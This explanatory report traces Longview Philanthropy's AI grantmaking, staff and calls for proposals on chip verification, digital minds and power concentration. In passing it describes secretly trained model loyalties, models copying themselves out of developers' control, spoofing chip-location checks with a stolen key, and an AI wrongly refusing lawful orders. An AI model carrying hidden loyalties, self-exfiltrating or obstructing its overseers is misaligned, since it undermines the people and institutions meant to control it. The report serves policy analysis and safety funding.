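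Longview had a policy adviser at the OECD before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hamish Hobbs, who had previously advised the UK government's Office for AI, took up the role in November 2021, according to The Org's *Hamish Hobbs*, a profile on a site that publishes company staff charts. Longview Philanthropy's *Hamish Hobbs* describes the project there as working out how the OECD could help countries manage "long-term, extreme risks", a category that includes AI but is much broader.

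Money specifically for AI policy probably came later, in 2023. Open Philanthropy gives no date for its €720,000 OECD grant to Longview, which was for developing policies that could reduce existential risks from AI. But its list of grants to Longview runs from newest to oldest, and this one appears between the December 2023 operating grants and a grant for a 2023 event.

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, with 54 experts from at least 21 countries, first met on July 13, 2023 (OECD, 2023). The unit where Hobbs worked helped convene the group, and OECD's *Hamish Hobbs* lists Hobbs as a member. So Longview was interested in policy before ChatGPT, but the AI grant doesn't show this.

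Longview's first known AI specialist of this period was Aidan O'Gara, who started as program officer for technical AI safety in May 2024, according to The Org's page *Aidan O'Gara*. By June 2026, O'Gara was leading Longview's grantmaking on US AI policy, according to Longview Philanthropy's page *Aidan O'Gara*.

In mid-2025, Longview Philanthropy advertised for two AI grantmakers, one for US policy and one generalist. By the end of the year, it was describing US policy advocacy as an underfunded priority it had supported, and hardware-enabled mechanisms and digital sentience as emerging fields it had helped start.

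### Active grantmaking

Longview also put more weight on active grantmaking. The 2025 advertisement asked grantmakers to monitor opportunities, investigate them and propose new areas. By June 2026, Longview wanted them to recruit founders, encourage existing organizations to start new teams and publish requests for proposals.

In the invented example of the project on data centers' electricity use, a passive funder waits for the four-person non-profit to apply. An active funder notices that nobody is studying the question, finds an engineer who could, and offers money to start. Active funding can fill gaps that no applicant has spotted, but staff who thought of a project and recruited its founder may find it harder to judge the results impartially when the grant comes up for renewal.

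A request for proposals is less hands-on, because Longview chooses the problem and applicants suggest solutions. Longview has published such requests in three fields since 2025.

### Hardware-enabled mechanisms, 2025

Training the most advanced AI models takes many scarce, specialized chips, so governments can influence AI development by controlling who has them. But to do this, they need to know where the chips are and how their owners use them. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* sought ways to build checks on location and use into the chips or the software that runs on them. Longview hoped these checks would help enforce US export controls, protect models from theft, and make a US-China agreement on AI verifiable.

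To check a chip's location, a trusted server could send it a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds can't have come from more than about 500 kilometers away. Using several servers can narrow down the position. Longview wanted accuracy to within roughly 100 to 500 kilometers, enough for export controls without revealing the chip's exact address.

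The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't speed it up to make the chip look closer. Theft of the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies is a more serious problem. Someone with the key could move the chip to a banned country and have a computer in a permitted one answer for it. Longview wanted researchers to test a prototype against both kinds of attack.

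The call also covered limits on how fast data can leave a machine. If a model takes up 500 gigabytes and the limit is one megabyte per second, a thief needs almost six days to copy it, which gives the developer time to notice. Longview wanted sensors that could detect from a chip's power consumption whether it is training or running a model. The invented electricity project would have fitted this part of the call.

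Longview argued that ordinary companies mostly follow the rules without such devices, and that a hostile state willing to cheat openly would probably defeat the devices. They would work best against those who want to cheat but fear getting caught, so they are useful for a treaty only while its members still care about being seen to comply.

Longview expected to award between $2 million and $10 million in total. It considered giving $2 million to $10 million, possibly the whole budget, to a single new organization, which would spend two to three years building a secure processor that could enforce many different rules on a chip. The call closed in June 2025, and Longview names no awards on its page.

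### Digital minds, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Longview, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures invited proposals on whether AI systems could be conscious or have experiences that matter morally, and how society should respond. Zach Freitas-Groff, the Longview grantmaker in charge, argued in *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (zdgroff 2025) that early decisions could be hard to reverse, because today's models may be the ancestors of those that shape the future and laws made now could last for a long time. Yet only a few dozen people worked on these questions full-time.

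The partners offered support for researchers, people changing careers and applied projects. Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* offers researchers $55,000 to $100,000 a year through a university, or $80,000 to $125,000 directly. Longview's *Request for Proposals* (2025) asks for applied projects such as mentorship programs, research on which features go along with sentience, and plans for governing a society that includes conscious AI, but gives no total budget for them.

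Longview doesn't name the winners on these pages, but the $240,000 University of Pennsylvania fellowship in its US tax filings probably went to one of them. Two years at $100,000 a year, plus the 10% research budget Longview offered, comes to $220,000, leaving $20,000 for staff benefits.

The round attracted more good projects than the partners could pay for. Longview still had about $2.5 million in vetted but unfunded projects when it launched its private Digital Sentience Fund, according to a copy of the fund's page on Granted AI, a grant search site. Longview could check how many of those projects later went ahead with other funding.

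Longview ran the call again in 2026, using the broader term "digital minds". It expected typical project grants of $50,000 to $2 million and raised the maximum for researchers to $150,000 a year, according to its *Request for Proposals* (2026). The deadline was July 24, and that page lists no awards either.

Longview Philanthropy's *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* explains that three research topics gained weight in the second round. One was what would make an AI system's experiences good or bad, a question researchers had neglected compared with whether it has experiences at all. Another was when models can accurately report on their own internal states. The third was trade between AI agents, because agents had become more independent over the year. Longview also wanted more work on how society should respond if people come to believe that AI systems have moral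 status, whether or not they do.

### The dispute over the Digital Sentience Fund

The forum commenter who endorsed the Frontier AI Fund in 2025 tentatively objected to the Digital Sentience Fund, expecting it to pay for miscellaneous research and unfocused field-building. The commenter thought funders should start from the outcomes that matter most, such as preventing an AI takeover or making the distant future go well if one doesn't happen, and work backward to what people should do now.

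Freitas-Groff replied that the fund's main goal was to make the long-term future go well, through work fairly directly related to the wellbeing of AIs. Preventing a takeover was a less important goal. Freitas-Groff would probably rank the commenter's preferred projects near the top, but saw broader research and field-building as some of the best ways to reach the same main goal.

The commenter was only partly persuaded. They thought people who join the field to ask whether today's models are conscious might never turn to the much larger question of what kinds of minds will eventually fill the universe, and Longview might be unable to redirect them. On that view, field-building had almost no value. According to another reply, society will settle the larger question politically, so the right preparation is to build a community with a good reputation, sound research and trusted relationships.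 The commenter said they did not know what people should do now.

The 2026 call gives some support to Freitas-Groff's view. Longview favored applicants who understood how digital minds relate to catastrophic risk, and it asked for work on how different AI futures should change the field's priorities. But it still considered the shortage of people the main obstacle, so the commenter's worry about whom it recruits still applies. If Longview named the 2025 fellows, outsiders could check in a few years whether they had moved on to long-term questions.

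### Extreme power concentration, 2026

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* addressed the risk that a small group could use AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. In the past, anyone seizing power needed soldiers, officials and judges to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. If AI systems do those jobs, that protection may disappear. It might also be possible for a small group to keep the most advanced systems for itself, or secretly train a widely used model to favor the group's interests.

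Longview thought steps toward such control could plausibly happen within five years and be very hard to reverse. It admitted it had no detailed forecasts of how this would unfold.

The twelve priority areas covered very different kinds of work:

- To understand the threat, Longview wanted basic research, monitoring of AI companies and governments, and training for newcomers.
- For AI companies and their models, it wanted ways to detect secret loyalties, company policies against helping anyone seize power, and AI that follows the law.
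- For governments, it wanted oversight of official AI use and safeguards against the misuse of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.
- For society more widely, it wanted research on economic upheaval, AI tools that inform citizens, and analysis of how to spread computing power among democracies.

Some of the solutions carry their own risks. For example, an independent registry of approved models could reveal whether someone had tampered with one, but a government could also use it to control which models companies train. Longview told applicants to consider such misuse. Law-following AI is also difficult because an official might give a system an order that looks valid but that a court would probably overturn. The system could then wrongly obstruct the government by refusing or help it break the law by obeying.

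Longview typically expected grants to provide $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, and career funding to last about three months. It excluded partisan work and anything aimed at influencing elections. Applications closed on July 2, 2026, and the call's page lists no total budget or awards.

Applicants only had to submit a 300-word project proposal, so Longview had to do most of its investigation afterward. The digital minds deadline came three weeks later, and Longview was hiring US policy grantmakers at the same time, which was a lot of work for a team of about ten.

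### The AI team in November 2026

In early 2025, Longview had four grantmakers across its two programs, probably two of them working on AI. It started 2026 with six AI grantmakers. By November, it listed ten AI program staff, including a chief of staff.

| Name | Role | Stated focus |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Aird | Program director | Leads AI grantmaking |
| Suryansh Mehta | Chief of staff | Strategy, grantmaking and special projects |
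| Zach Freitas-Groff | Program officer | Digital minds, AI governance in middle powers, life after transformative AI |
| Ajay Karpur | Program officer | AI security |
| Will Hodgkins | Program officer | Technical AI governance, including compute verification |
| Ben Stewart | Program officer | None listed |
| Kendrea Beers | Senior program associate | US AI policy |
| Harrison Gietz | Senior program associate | None listed |
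| Austin Smith | Program associate | Digital minds |
| Luke Marks | Program associate | Compute verification |

Most of the priorities have at least one specialist. Hodgkins and Marks continue the hardware work under the name compute verification, which means checking how AI chips are used. Karpur works on AI security, which covers the theft and sabotage of advanced models, as well as models copying themselves out of their developers' control. Nobody lists power concentration as a focus, although a program officer launched the call for proposals on it, according to Longview Philanthropy's *New RFP on extreme power concentration*.

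The clearest mismatch between Longview's priorities and its listed staff is in US AI policy. Longview called it one of its main priorities in June and planned to hire one to three people for it, ideally including a program officer. In November, only Beers, a senior associate, listed it as a focus. O'Gara, who had led the work, was still the named contact for the Frontier AI Fund in August but no longer appeared on the page in November. Longview has not publicly explained why. Stewart or Gietz may work on US policy, or new staff may not have started yet.

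Longview advertised for a director in the summer of 2025, and Aird arrived around the start of 2026. Longview Philanthropy's *AI Programme Director* (2025) lists setting the team's strategy first among the duties, so Aird probably had considerable influence over the 2026 priorities.

Aird also has close ties to two organizations Longview has funded. Longview Philanthropy's *Michael Aird* lists him as a former associate director of an AI center at RAND and a board member of MATS. Each organization received more than $1 million from Longview's US charity, probably in 2025, before Aird took over. Donors considering a new grant to MATS may want to ask who at Longview is making the decision.

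### Whether ChatGPT caused the shift

ChatGPT made AI a mainstream topic, and in 2023 governments began seriously debating how to regulate it. Some of Longview's later grants depended on those debates, including its 2024 grants for work on the EU's code of practice.

The little surviving material from Longview in 2023 and early 2024 doesn't suggest a sudden change of direction. A Longview job advertisement that was online by May 2024, copied on Apply4U, listed nuclear war and engineered pandemics before the misuse of advanced AI among its examples of global catastrophes. This is weak evidence, since the advertisement was for a personnel job and may have reused older text. But the largest visible changes came in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

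Longview also lost a major funder in late 2022. By July of that year, it had received $15 million from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the crypto exchange FTX. FTX collapsed in November, the month ChatGPT came out, so timing alone can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of losing that funder.

Funding for operations explains the timing of Longview's growth better than ChatGPT does. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to Longview in October 2024, the same quarter the Frontier AI Fund launched. The service for donors giving over $100,000 and most of the AI hiring followed in 2025. ChatGPT may have helped convince the donors who already accepted the case for AI risk, but Longview hasn't described how they came to that view.

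Individual staff probably had more influence on the choice of specialties. For years before launching the 2025 call, Freitas-Groff had considered digital sentience neglected. The hardware call cites a 2025 paper by O'Gara and others. Gaps left by larger funders may also have influenced the choice, especially in US policy advocacy, but Longview has published no comparison of funding by topic to support this.

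Later advances in AI also influenced the calls. Freitas-Groff noted that Anthropic devoted 22 of the 123 pages in its Claude 4 report to whether the model might have moral status. The 2026 call on power concentration cites AI agents' growing ability to work on their own and the prospect of AI doing AI research. ChatGPT probably helped by drawing the attention of donors and governments, but it doesn't explain why Longview chose chip hardware, digital minds and power concentration over other AI problems.
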